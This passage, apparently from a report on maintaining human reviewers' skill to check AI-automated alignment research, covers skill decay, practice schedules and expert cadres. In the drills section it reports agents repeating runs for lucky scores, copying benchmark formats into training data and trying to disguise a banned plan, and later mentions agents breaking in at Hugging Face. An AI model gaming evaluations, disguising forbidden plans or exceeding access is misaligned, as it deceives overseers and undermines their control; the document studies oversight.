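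The sociology of science offers a stronger reason to doubt that every reviewer needs hands-on practice. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argue that people can come to understand a practice by talking enough with those who do it. They call this interactional expertise, and claim that it can make people as good as practitioners at technical judgements, even though it doesn't enable them to do the work. Peer reviewers and managers of technical projects depend on it.

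To test the idea, they use an imitation game in which a judge questions a practitioner and a non-practitioner without knowing who is who. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes their result that judges could not tell colour-blind people from people who see colours normally. Collins, a sociologist, passed as a gravitational-wave physicist after spending nearly a decade among physicists in the field. These successes are weaker evidence than they might seem, because colour-blind people have spent their whole lives talking with people who see colours, and in Collins's test the organisers banned mathematical questions and removed clues to his writing style. The game also tests whether someone can talk convincingly about a field, which is a different skill from finding a hidden flaw in new work.

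Collins once came close to doing the latter. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors with four-kilometre arms. Barish claimed that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already reached low enough noise, so the larger detectors mostly needed its results scaled up. Collins asked whether the prototype had run in the configuration that the larger detectors would use. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that the new configuration could add noise, though he thought engineers could deal with it. Research reviewers need to ask this kind of question.

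However, Collins relied on the arguments of Bob Spero, a physicist who had become disaffected with the project. Collins and Evans suggest that interactional expertise decays or becomes distorted without regular contact with people who do the work, although they say this still needs testing. If they are right, automation would remove the people reviewers need to talk to. Those conversations may stop even sooner, since Anthropic's staff said they now ask Claude many of the questions they used to ask colleagues.

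Reviewers could instead talk to the agents, since the agents would be doing the research, but it is unclear whether this would work. Reviewers would be learning what good research looks like from the systems they are supposed to check, and could pick up those systems' blind spots. Agents can also explain almost anything clearly, and Collins and Evans warn that a clear explanation can make readers feel they understand a science when they don't.

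Contact with specialists also teaches people which published work to ignore. Collins and Evans give the example of a 1996 paper by the physicist Joseph Weber that gravitational-wave physicists disregarded. An outsider who relied on the published literature could easily have taken it seriously.

Collins did not think his expertise entitled him to settle technical questions in physics. Unlike Collins, Barish had to act on his judgement and take responsibility for it. A reviewer who can block the release of an AI model is in Barish's position, so someone who can discuss the research well but has never had to make such decisions may not be ready for the job.

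Interactional expertise is therefore a reason not to make every reviewer practise every skill, but some people have to keep doing hands-on research so that the others can learn from them.

### A procedure for ranking skills

A lab could rank the skills its reviewers need in five steps:

1. List the serious flaws in recent projects, and note which skill it took, or would have taken, to find each one. Include flaws that reviewers missed and somebody found later. Otherwise, a skill that the reviewers have already lost will look unimportant.
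2. Set aside any skill whose mistakes are immediately obvious or that reliable software can check.
3. Estimate how quickly people lose each remaining skill. Until the lab has its own test results, it can give priority to reasoning skills that people have not used for months.
4. Estimate how many hours a useful practice session takes. Practising part of a task may be enough. Sketching a comparison before seeing the agent's version might take an hour, while running the experiment could take days.
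5. Rank the skills by importance to checking, and put the faster-fading one first when two are about equally important. Then use the cost to decide how people should practise and how many of them need to. A cheap exercise shouldn't move an unimportant skill up the list.

For the two agent-written papers, designing comparisons would come first because it accounts for the most objections and reviewers can practise it quickly. Judging what a result means would also rank high, since one wrong conclusion undermined a main claim in the paper on data alarms. Reading raw records would rank high too, because the logs showed how the agents had chosen their methods, although none of the ten objections depended on reading them. The lab might ask only a few people to keep up debugging, which takes longer to practise and mattered less here, and would not try to maintain skill in setting up machines.

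Ten objections are too few to set a real lab's priorities, and the ranking will need regular updates as the agents improve. For example, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent found and used a dataset with real changes, which had been a weak point of the first attempt.

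## Setting how often to practise

Once a lab ranks the skills its reviewers need, it has to decide how often they should practise each one. For over a century, psychologists have studied how unused skills fade, but mostly with simple tasks, so their results give a lab only rough guidance.

### How unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from adults who learned a task, stopped practising it and later took a test. About 8,700 people took part, mostly in laboratory studies. The table shows the average change in performance, in standard deviations.

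| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.27 standard deviations means the average person now does worse than about 90% of people did straight after training. Arthur and colleagues write that after a year people performed at less than 92% of their earlier level, but that doesn't follow from this measure.

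Longer gaps generally went with larger losses, but the measured loss was smaller in the third month than in the second week, and people presumably didn't improve in between. The studies with different gaps also used different tasks, and the figure for more than a year comes from only three results.

Cognitive tasks showed an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations and physical tasks 0.75, which fits the finding that airline pilots kept their hand control better than their ability to navigate. Tasks scored on accuracy showed a loss of 1.00, and tasks scored on speed only 0.32. Reviewing research is cognitive work that depends on accuracy, so both comparisons suggest that reviewers would lose more skill than people doing physical or speed-based tasks. However, the comparisons pool results from all lengths of disuse, so differences in time without practice could explain part of the gaps. Another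 meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also found that greater cognitive demands went with more loss, but only modest losses on complex tasks.

*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) used a much larger body of research (457 sources) but covered only skills with a physical component, such as resuscitation. Accuracy fell by a further 0.08 standard deviations for each month of little or no use. According to the journal article *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), people lost half their training gains in about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

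Experienced reviewers may lose skill more slowly than these figures suggest. Tatel found that accuracy declined less on real-world tasks than on laboratory tasks, and that occasional practice or testing slowed the loss. Arthur and colleagues also cite a study in which people with earlier training later remembered more than everyone else, although both groups had finished the new training at the same level. Most alignment reviewers have years of earlier training, and some of their daily work still exercises part of the skill.

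### Practising past the first success, and spreading practice out

Overlearning means continuing to practise a task after first getting it right. If someone needs ten attempts to do a task without error, another five is 50% overlearning. Earlier reviews called it the most important influence on how well people retain a skill. Arthur and colleagues found little difference between degrees of overlearning, but only 30 of their results included information on it, and the range was narrow. They point out that people keep improving after their first perfect attempt, so overlearning may just mean learning the task properly. A reviewer who finds the flaw in one practice project should therefore probably do several more.

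Spreading practice out also helps. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect* (Donovan and Radosevich, 1999) combined 63 studies and found that people who spaced their practice did 0.46 standard deviations better on average than people who did it all at once, though the benefit depended on the task.

The most practical evidence on intervals comes from cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), a skill medical staff must remember but may rarely perform. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, a systematic review, found that people retained the skill better after spaced training than after a single session, although many studies followed them only briefly and several had a moderate to high risk of bias. In *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025) found no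 difference between training every three months and every six, and concluded that six may be enough. The three-month group scored 83% on chest compression depth and the six-month group scored 75%, but the margins of error overlapped.

A review of CPR for children, *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, found no agreement on the best interval between practice sessions. It reports that as little as two minutes of practice a month might help, but warns that frequent sessions cost more and can lead people to drop out. Two minutes is enough time to practise chest compressions, but not to look for a confound in an unfamiliar experiment. Research reviewers will need longer sessions, which will probably have to be less frequent.

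### Calculating an interval

A lab can turn a minimum standard into a practice interval with a simple formula for exponential decay:

P(t) = P0 exp(−t/T)

Here P0 is the share of flaws a reviewer finds just after practice, and P(t) is the share they find after t months without it. T sets the speed of the loss. After T months, the reviewer finds about 37% as many flaws as at the start. If the share must not fall below Pmin, the longest safe gap is

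t = T ln(P0/Pmin)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer finds 85% of flaws, must stay above 70%, and has a T of 24 months. The reviewer needs a refresher after 24 × ln(0.85/0.70) months, or about 4.7 months. This interval is proportional to T.

| T (months) | Refresher needed after (months) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 2.3 |
| 24 | 4.7 |
| 48 | 9.3 |
| 96 | 18.6 |

How long a reviewer can wait before a refresher also depends on their starting level. With T at 24 months, a reviewer who starts at 90% can wait six months, while one who starts at 75% can wait less than two. An interval based on the team's average would leave the weaker reviewers below the standard for part of the time. If a refresher takes a month to work, it has to begin a month earlier.

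Nobody appears to have measured T for research skills. It can't be calculated from the meta-analyses, because they report losses in standard deviations and not as a share of flaws missed. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fitted a model of skill loss to cases from four other fields and got rates that differed by a factor of about 25. Two of those cases, the Polish colonoscopy study and the trial with secondary-school mathematics students, didn't cleanly measure the loss of an existing skill. If T were that uncertain for research, a lab couldn't tell whether its reviewers needed practice every month or every two years.

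A lab would also struggle to estimate T from a few tests of its own. Suppose a reviewer finds 17 of 20 flaws today and 15 of 20 after six months without practice. That implies a T of about 48 months. If the reviewer had found one flaw fewer the second time, the estimate would be 31 months, and with one more it would be 99. A difference of one flaw either way would mean a recommended gap of anywhere from 6 to 19 months.

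The exponential curve may also be the wrong shape. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method in Team Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* cites a study of medical students who still had 90% of their CPR skill a month after training. The figure was down to 74% at a year and a half, then barely changed between the last two tests, from 62% at 30 months to 61% at 42. No single value of T fits these figures, since the one-month result gives a T of about 9 months and the 42-month result gives about 85 months. Some researchers have applied the same kind of calculation to real data like these, and have suggested retraining after 18 to 24 months to keep at least 70% of the skill.

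Memory researchers often use a power law instead, in which people forget quickly at first and then more and more slowly:

P(t) = P0 (1 + t/s)^(−b)

With s at one month and b at 0.195, this curve matches the exponential example at the start and after a year, when both reviewers find about 52% of flaws. But the power-law reviewer falls below 70% after only 1.7 months, and after three years still finds 42% of flaws, compared with 19% for the exponential reviewer. A lab that tested people only once a year couldn't distinguish the two curves and might schedule the first refresher far too late.

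The decline in skill could also follow other shapes. Tatel chose a straight line because curved alternatives either fitted no better or implied that skills would at some point improve without practice. In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a levelling-off curve to data from Arthur and colleagues, who had declined to fit any curve because the data were too skewed. If skill levels off above the minimum standard, reviewers need no refreshers to meet it.

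Until a lab has better data, practising every three months seems a sensible starting point. In the example, that would be often enough for any T above about 15 months. The lab could practise less often if repeated tests showed no decline, or more often for skills that faded faster.

### When there is time to relearn

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, which psychologists call savings. Tatel cites early twentieth-century studies in which people who had lost a motor skill needed far fewer attempts to regain it than to learn it. This is the best argument against constant practice, because a lab could let a skill fade and restore it when needed.

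But someone who relearns quickly may still perform badly at first. Tatel gives the example of an adult who gets back on a bicycle after years away, wobbles a little and soon rides smoothly. A poor start matters much more in resuscitation, where the patient's survival may depend on the first compressions.

In alignment research, reviewers could relearn lost skills in time for a model release or safety assessment scheduled months ahead, or while a project is on hold if the company is willing to wait. But they can't relearn them in time to catch a flaw in work they are approving today. A sudden problem with the agents could also require many reviewers to relearn at once, when few people with current skills are free to teach them.

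Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that training begun after a problem appears can't protect decisions made before the training takes effect. In their example, an organisation loses 10% of its checking ability in each period, and new training takes four periods to take effect. To stay at the required level in the meantime, the organisation has to start with about 37% more ability than it needs. It can therefore safely rely on retraining people later only if they have skill to spare.

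In Krakauer's mathematical model, people whose skill has fallen below a certain level delegate more and so lose more skill, and they may stay dependent even after the tool becomes somewhat less available. Krakauer acknowledges that the evidence for such a trap is mostly correlational. The studies of savings are direct evidence that people can recover, but they tested simple motor skills. It is unknown how quickly a researcher would recover the ability to judge an experiment, and people who never had that ability would have to learn it from scratch.

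### Remembering everything and still falling behind

Reviewers can also get worse without forgetting anything, because their knowledge becomes obsolete when researchers switch to new methods or when new models fail in new ways. An expert on one method of training models to be honest may remember every detail of it and still not know what usually goes wrong with the method that replaces it.

Suppose 40% of the work a reviewer now sees uses a method they never learned. They still find 85% of the flaws in the familiar work, but only half that share in the rest. Overall they find 68%, below the 70% standard, even though they haven't forgotten anything.

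Practising on old projects with known flaws can keep reviewers from forgetting a skill, but they need to practise on recent work with current models to keep their knowledge from becoming obsolete. Savings also help less with obsolescence, since nobody can relearn a method they never knew. How quickly knowledge goes out of date probably depends on the skill. Knowing how to choose a proper control will matter as long as people run experiments, whereas familiarity with a particular training program may be useless within a year. If a lab's reviewers practise only on old cases, their scores could hold steady while the reviewers become less useful.

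There is no reliable estimate of either time scale for alignment research. But the rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research suggests that AI is changing the work quickly. This doesn't show how fast reviewers' knowledge goes out of date, but a lab would be unwise to assume last year's exercises are still good enough.

### If the handover takes one year, or ten

If AI takes over most alignment research within a year, the reviewers will mostly be people who already have the skill, because newcomers won't have enough time to learn it. In the example with T at 24 months, each reviewer would need two refreshers, after about 4.7 and 9.3 months. Without them, the reviewer would find only about 52% of flaws by the end of the year. If T were ten years, the same reviewer would still find 77% after a year without practice and wouldn't need a refresher. The lab couldn't wait to measure T, because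 a six-month test of skill loss would take up half the handover.

The reviewer in the example would need about 25 refreshers over ten years. The lab would have time to measure how fast its people lose each skill and adjust the schedule. But most of today's methods might no longer be in use by then, so what people practise would have to change with the research. Refreshers also couldn't replace the many experts who would have left.

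Nobody knows in advance how long the handover will take, and underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. If a lab keeps people in practice for a handover that finishes early, it loses some hours of their time. But if it skips practice because it expects to finish in a year, and still relies on human reviewers after three years, the reviewer in the example would by then be finding fewer than one flaw in five.

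## Designing practice for alignment researchers

A refresher every three months helps only if it exercises the skill researchers are losing. An alignment lab can choose among exercises that take from half an hour to two weeks. They differ in what they teach and how soon participants find out whether they were right.

### Feedback and effort

The psychologist Anders Ericsson used the term deliberate practice for exercises that target a particular weakness, give quick feedback and let the person try again. Ordinary reviewing often does none of this. A reviewer may approve forty projects a year without learning which approvals were wrong, and so keep making the same mistake.

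Psychologists dispute how much deliberate practice matters. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald found that it accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sport, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. Ericsson objected that many of the included studies counted activities that didn't meet his definition of deliberate practice. These figures describe differences between people, so even the low figure for professions doesn't measure how much a particular researcher would lose by stopping practice.

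Another psychologist, Robert Bjork, coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice slower but help people remember more later. Two examples are spacing out practice and recalling an answer instead of rereading it. People tend not to enjoy them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites research in which students thought they had learned more from easy, passive lessons but did better after demanding, active ones. A lab that asks its reviewers which exercises they find useful may therefore end up with the easy ones. Difficulty doesn't help by itself, though. In the trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, beginners often couldn't act on feedback that only prompted them to reflect.

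### Writing down a verdict first

The least time-consuming exercise can be done during ordinary reviewing. Before opening the agent's conclusions or an AI reviewer's report, the reviewer reads the question, the method and the raw results, then writes down what the results show, the most serious weakness and what evidence would change their mind. This takes perhaps half an hour and gives the reviewer practice in spotting confounds and judging what a result means. Mitchell and colleagues call it pre-commitment and recommend it to protect against anchoring.

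Buçinca and colleagues tested a version of it with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, made suggestions. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to ask for it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people in the other three set-ups. People without the AI got 49% of the same questions right.

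Making people think first seems to reduce the harm but doesn't eliminate it. The three set-ups did not differ significantly, so deciding first may be no better than a short wait. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, the set-ups made no difference. The experiment also measured only how much people relied on AI at the time, so it can't show whether anyone kept a skill for longer.

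People who decided before seeing the AI's answer could still change theirs afterward. A lab should therefore keep the first verdict and ask for a reason whenever a reviewer changes it. Comparing the reviewer's first verdict with the AI's gives immediate feedback, but the AI may be wrong. The reviewer gets better feedback later if somebody runs the experiment that would settle the disagreement.

The exercise fails when reviewers write something too vague to be wrong, such as "needs more controls". The hospital team that bet a coffee on its AI system's output avoided this because everyone had to make a definite prediction. The team predicted only what the AI would propose, but reviewers also need to predict whether the proposal will be right.

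### Working on the same problem as the AI

In parallel work, a researcher and an agent tackle the same problem separately and then compare their answers. The human baseline in the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues is a template for this. Each researcher picked the alignment failure they felt most able to fix and had up to eight hours per idea. They were given the rules, the list of benchmarks and worked examples, and filled in a form describing the training objective, the data sources and how they would generate the training data. A second expert reviewed each idea and could approve it, ask for changes or reject it. The study team then implemented the idea, trained the model three times with different random seeds and scored it on the same benchmarks as the agents' methods. At $150 an hour, the researcher's time cost at most $1,200 per idea, excluding review and implementation.

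One pair of ideas from the study shows what a researcher could learn from the comparison. The task was to stop a small model from stating falsehoods under pressure. The best human idea and the best agent method both relied on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without pressure. Both also guarded against the model learning to contradict everyone. The human added some examples in which the pressure was towards the truth. The agent built pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model had to rely on whether the statement was true to choose its response.

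The agent's version is the tidier control, and a researcher who had just spent a day on the same problem would be well placed to see why. Unlike the agent's version, the human idea concentrated the training on prompts where the model had given in. Neither score shows which of these details mattered. The researcher could find out by changing one detail and rerunning the training, which takes about half an hour on one GPU.

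A lab would need to change the study's setup before using it for practice. Researchers in the study couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, which removed the most useful part of deliberate practice. The lab should let them revise. It should also show them the result for each benchmark, because the study's combined score rates an idea that fixes three of the four benchmarks no higher than one that fixes none. The study also allowed researchers to use AI assistants to find papers and write up their ideas. Help with finding papers seems harmless, but people often discover the gaps in an idea by writing it up, so help with that could make the practice less useful.

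The exercise gives little practice in framing a question, because the study team had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks. It could also discourage researchers, since they will probably lose to the agents. A lab is unlikely to get better methods out of it, so it would be paying mainly for the researchers' practice.

### Rebuilding a result from scratch

In this exercise, the researcher reads an agent's description of its method and writes the program again without looking at the agent's code. This gives practice in coding, debugging and tracing a reported number back to what a program did. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues wrote suitable descriptions, because an AI monitor rejected any that left out a detail needed to reproduce the run. Methods this small need little computing time. A person might need three days, though that is a guess.

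The feedback is fairly objective, because the researcher can compare the new score with the reported one. If the two differ much, the researcher has to find out whether the error is in their own code, the agent's code or the description. That search is probably the most valuable part, since programmers who learned a library without AI seem to have benefited from fixing their own errors.

A researcher can match an agent's score by rebuilding the agent's program line by line, without ever asking whether it tested the right thing. The exercise should therefore end with a change to the design. For example, the researcher could swap the dataset, predict the effect on the score and run the experiment again.

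Software staff in a workshop run by Ehsan and colleagues proposed a similar monthly drill, in which programmers would rewrite a piece of billing code from scratch. The idea arose from an imagined case in which AI-written code passed its tests but rounded pennies the wrong way. The workshop did not test whether the drill would help.

### Whole projects without AI

Only a whole project gives practice in every skill, including turning a vague worry into a question and deciding when to give up on an approach. It also most closely matches what Mitchell and colleagues call skill maintenance exercises, in which people regularly do the underlying task without AI. They recommend these exercises but have not tested them.

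Practising on whole projects takes a lot of time, much of it spent on work that reviewers don't need to stay good at. A lab could let AI set up machines and fix crashes, but leave the question, the comparison, the data and the interpretation to people. It would have to state this boundary clearly and check that people keep to it, since a researcher with a deadline may be even more tempted to use AI than the programmers who broke the rule against it in Shen and Tamkin's pilots.

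Researchers get feedback on a project slowly, mostly as criticism from colleagues. Once a researcher has finished, the lab can get more out of the project by giving an AI agent the same question and asking the researcher to review the agent's paper, as Kirgis and colleagues did. However, researchers who have already worked on the question may favour their own way of answering it.

Researchers may also choose projects they already know how to do. Such a project can feel productive without exercising their weakest skill, so a colleague should help choose it.

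### Switching between assisted and unassisted work

Rotation means doing some live work with AI and some without it. The lab can use the results of the unassisted work, so it loses only the extra time that work takes. Rotation can exercise any skill, depending on the task, but researchers get no feedback unless somebody checks their work.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation to counter both fatigue and excessive reliance on agents. They cite two studies, one on how well people monitor automated systems and one on how bored people get while supervising unmanned vehicles, but neither is about keeping a research skill. The colonoscopy studies are more relevant because doctors in Poland and Japan switched between working with AI and without it. Only the Polish doctors' detection rate fell, and both studies have problems, so the evidence doesn't settle whether rotation protects people,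 and a lab shouldn't assume that it is enough.

If researchers can choose when to work without AI, they will probably save the hard tasks for the days when they have it. The lab can prevent this by scheduling the unassisted days in advance. It should also have a colleague review the unassisted work as carefully as they would review an agent's.

Some professionals already do this. In the hospital study by Ehsan and colleagues, one doctor outlined tumours and organs by hand in one session a week, and recorded it as quality assurance for the AI. Another counted instant approvals of the AI's work and, after three in a row, reviewed a case with the AI off. Like the Anthropic engineers' occasional work without Claude, these are personal habits that no employer requires, and nobody measured whether they help.

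Hospital staff in another of the workshops proposed monthly planning drills without AI, done in the time AI had saved. They doubted such routines would last unless they became part of normal work. "It has to live in our existing workflows or it dies," one physicist said. This is a reason to use written verdicts and unassisted half-days, since both use projects the lab has to review or finish anyway.

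### Drills on flawed studies

In a review drill, several people read the same study, write down the flaws they find, and then learn the correct answer. A drill takes a few hours and can focus on one skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar training, in which people learn what errors to expect from AI and how to tell correct work from work that is merely fluent.

The hard part is finding studies with confirmed flaws. Follow-up experiments are a good source because they show whether a suspected flaw was real. The drills in the table are based on some results from Chen and colleagues, who reported the limitations themselves.

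| What the reviewer reads | What the reviewer should ask | What further checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trained a model against one test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes) and closed 71% of the gap | Does the method work on other tests? | It closed 2% of the gap on one other test and made the model worse on another (−12%) |
| Training made a model much better at refusing disguised harmful requests | Does it now refuse harmless requests too? | On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for this closed 80% of the gap, while those that passed closed 29% |
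| The best methods for ten alignment failures all passed a check on general abilities | How large a loss could the check have missed? | About 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them |

The last example is the most instructive, because the check sounds reassuring and the researchers applied it correctly. The check can rule out a collapse in the model's abilities but not smaller changes.

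A lab could also build drills from its own rejected work. The agents in the same study cheated mostly by repeating runs in the hope of a lucky score, but in ten cases the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan. An AI monitor had already caught all of these cases, so a drill made only from them wouldn't prepare people for the ones that monitors miss. Disagreements between reviewers and agents may be more useful. One doctor in the hospital study described meetings where colleagues discussed cases in which they had disagreed with the AI.

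Drills can teach people to look only for flaws they have already seen, which may be why practice with puzzling instrument readings didn't help the airline pilots. Some of the studies in a drill should be sound, because people search harder when they know there is a flaw to find, and because a reviewer who rejects every study isn't much use.

### A quarter's practice for a team of ten

The schedule below assumes that each reviewer checks about one project a week and works 40 hours a week for 13 weeks, which gives the team 5,200 hours. Only the eight hours for devising a method in parallel with the AI come from a study. The other figures are estimates that a lab should replace with its own.

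| Practice | Who does it | Hours per person | Team hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a verdict first | Everyone, on 12 projects | 6 | 60 |
| Review drill | Everyone, once a month | 9 | 90 |
| Preparing the drill | A different person each month | 10 | 30 |
| Parallel work | Everyone, once | 12 | 120 |
| Live work without AI | Everyone, half a day a month | 12 | 120 |
| Rebuilding a result | Four people, once | 24 | 96 |
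| Whole project | Two people together, for two weeks | 80 | 160 |
| Total | | | 676 |

This comes to 13% of the team's time, or an average of about five hours per person each week. At the rate that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, it would cost about $101,000 a quarter. Someone who does only the exercises that everyone does would spend 39 hours on practice, while the two people on the whole project would spend 119.

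The 12 hours of parallel work consist of eight for devising a method, one for reviewing a colleague's method and three for comparing the results and trying a revision. The same four people could rebuild a result every quarter, because a lab doesn't need every reviewer to stay good at debugging. Everyone should take a turn at the whole project, but each person's turn comes only once every 15 months, which is a long gap for a skill as important as framing a question. In some of the quarters between turns, a researcher could practice this by starting the parallel exercise from a vague worry and choosing the benchmarks before seeing the agent's choice.

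The lab could spread the work out by scheduling rebuilding in the first month, parallel work in the second and the whole project in the third. The drills and unassisted half-days would continue throughout. The person who prepares a drill should already know the study well, since they won't get much practice from a flaw they had to look up.

Without the whole project and the rebuilding, the schedule would take 420 hours, or 8% of the team's time. But everyone's longest stretch of hands-on work on an experiment would be half a day, which is often too short to see the experiment fail and find out why. The other reviewers would also have fewer colleagues with recent research experience to learn from. A lab that has to save time should probably postpone the whole project for a quarter before it stops doing such projects altogether.

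### Are the practice problems too easy or too old?

A practice problem needs an answer that somebody knows or can soon find out. But the work that most needs checking is new and may have no agreed answer, so reviewers could get very good at the exercises without getting better at checking such work.

The age of the practice problems is easier to deal with, because written verdicts, parallel work and unassisted half-days all use current projects. Only the drills and the rebuilding need finished work, which a lab can take from the previous quarter.

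Practice problems can also involve larger models. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix all ten alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution scored 65% on an automated audit of the model's behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent could only create training data, and its best solution used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. A researcher could attempt the same task and compare their result with the agent's.

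Finding practice problems that are difficult enough is harder, because problems with quick, clear feedback tend to be the ones that agents already handle well. Having reviewers predict the result of the next test partly solves this. Suppose a reviewer has seen only how an agent's methods scored on the benchmarks, and has to predict how the models will behave in a more open-ended audit. In one such audit, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 on deception and the winning method scored 5.7, on a scale where lower is safer and the untrained model scored 7.5. A reviewer who trusted the ranking would have expected the winner to be clearly safer. The comparison covered only a few methods, so it is weak evidence about benchmarks in general, but it would have given the reviewer useful feedback. Each prediction gives the reviewer practice at judging whether a result holds outside the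 experiment, and they find out within days whether they were right.

Practice won't prepare researchers for all of their work. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. A reviewer who has practised only on half-hour training runs may not know what to look for. If nobody can safely create a danger, no later test will show whether a safety argument about it was right. Two reviewers can still write separate verdicts on such an argument and then try to explain any differences. This may expose an assumption that one of them hadn't noticed, but if they agree, they could both be wrong.

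## How many human experts it takes to check automated research

A lab that gave all its researchers as much practice as those ten reviewers would lose about an eighth of everyone's time. It could instead maintain an expert cadre, a small group of people who stay skilled enough to check work that most of their colleagues no longer do. The group's minimum size depends on the volume of research, how often reviewers notice a flaw in the work they check, and whether they all miss the same flaws.

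### The case for a small group

Most people at an AI company never have to judge an alignment experiment, so the company loses little if they can't. On the earlier estimate, practice costs about $101,000 a quarter for ten reviewers and would cost about $1 million for a hundred. A company with a small group can afford to train each reviewer more thoroughly and can pick people who are already good at finding flaws.

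AI tools could help the group check more research. An AI reviewer can read every report and send the doubtful ones to the experts. In case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the experts. Bowkis and colleagues suggest requiring agents to point out their important decisions so that reviewers can find them easily. They also propose experiments on tasks that an expert finds easy to judge and other people find hard, with the expert's verdict as the answer key. If ordinary staff with AI help reached the same verdicts, a lab could let them take over that kind of checking.

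Experts' verdicts are also useful for training AI systems to do research well. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field with few good examples to learn from and few experts to give feedback. But training on experts' approval doesn't correct the mistakes they miss, so a lab that does this should probably keep some experts' verdicts out of training.

### Why a few experts may not be enough

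More reports mean more errors in total, even if agents are no more careless than people. Bowkis and colleagues add that reviewers with a large backlog may hurry and catch fewer errors. Anthropic's monitoring figures give a sense of how large a backlog could get. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, the company's agents made over a billion decisions in August 2026, and an automated monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of them, or one in 47,000. Business Today reports that a second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, only one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of roughly 50 to 100 million a week. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so the figures don't measure how much research goes unchecked, but no group of experts could read more than a tiny fraction of that many transcripts.

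A small group also can't cover every specialism well. The study by Chen and colleagues dealt with ten alignment failures, and someone who knows a lot about sycophancy may not know what usually goes wrong in a test of deception. A group of ten could have one expert on each failure, but then nobody could give a second opinion, and if one expert resigned, the lab would have nobody who specialised in that failure until it had trained a replacement.

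Experts in the same field can also make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Most accepted it despite a lack of evidence, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity forced them to give it up. Asking a few more physicists in 1880 would not have exposed the mistake. Members of a cadre who trained together and discuss every case with each other may agree even more than a whole field does.

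Bowkis and colleagues also raise the problem that methods for aligning very advanced AI may rest on arguments that no human can follow. Adding more experts would not solve this.

Finally, a cadre of human experts usually depends on the company whose work it checks. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

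Outsiders can't tell from this which account is right. Either way, an employer can remove some of its experts in a day. The three researchers also fear that their former colleagues will now be less willing to disagree openly, and finding a flaw doesn't help if the reviewer keeps quiet about it.

Outside reviewers would reduce this dependence. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own staff's. OpenAI has also promised to let outside monitors in, and the dismissed researchers urged it to keep that promise. Embedded evaluators would still need the company's cooperation to see anything.

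### What reading a sample can find

Suppose a share p of reports is flawed, and a reviewer who reads a flawed report finds the flaw with probability s. Each report then has a probability of ps of revealing a flaw to the reviewer. After n reports, the chance that the reviewer has found at least one is

1 − (1 − ps)^n

If 1% of reports are flawed, a reviewer who reads 200 has a 63% chance of finding at least one flaw if they catch half of the flawed reports they read (s = 0.5), and an 80% chance if they catch four in five (s = 0.8). The less skilled reviewer would have to read about 320 reports to reach 80%, so practice can replace a good deal of reading. For a 95% chance, the two reviewers would need to read 598 and 373 reports. A lab has to measure s by testing its reviewers before it can use the formula.

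These percentages make the review sound more effective than it is, because finding one flawed report leaves the others undetected. If the agents wrote 5,000 reports, about 50 would be flawed. A random sample of 200 would include about two of those, and the reviewer would find one or both. Finding them is useful mainly as a sign of how careless the agents are.

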